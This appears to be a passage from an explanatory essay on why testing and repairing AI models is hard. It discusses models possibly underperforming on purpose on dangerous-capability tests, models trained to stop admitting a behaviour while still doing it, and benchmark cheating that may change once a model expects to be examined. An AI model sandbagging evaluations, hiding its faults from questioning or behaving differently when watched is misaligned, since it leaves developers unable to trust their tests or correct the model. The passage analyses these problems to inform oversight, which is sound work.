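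Developers also use test results to decide what a model can't do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts in making novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. This prediction from performance is reasonable if the model was doing its best. If it might have underperformed on purpose, the same scores are much weaker evidence, and Taylor and colleagues' audit suggests that more conversation with the model may not reveal whether it did.

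Repairing a model seems to require more than recognising its behaviour. To build test cases, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to stop admitting to a behaviour. The models largely stopped admitting to it, but the behaviour remained. Had this been an attempted repair, a developer who relied on asking the models about their faults would have concluded that the training had removed them. She could avoid this mistake by testing for the behaviour directly, even without knowing its cause. But those tests cover only the situations she tries, and if she doesn't know what the training changed, she has less reason to expect the repair to hold in others.

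Knowing one cause may not be enough either. A company could apply peralice's finding by adding the line about a benchmark to every prompt that Fable 5.2 receives from real users. This might work for a while, since the line does affect cheating, but nobody has shown how it does so. If it works by making the model expect to be examined, it could stop working once a later version learns that the line appears everywhere.
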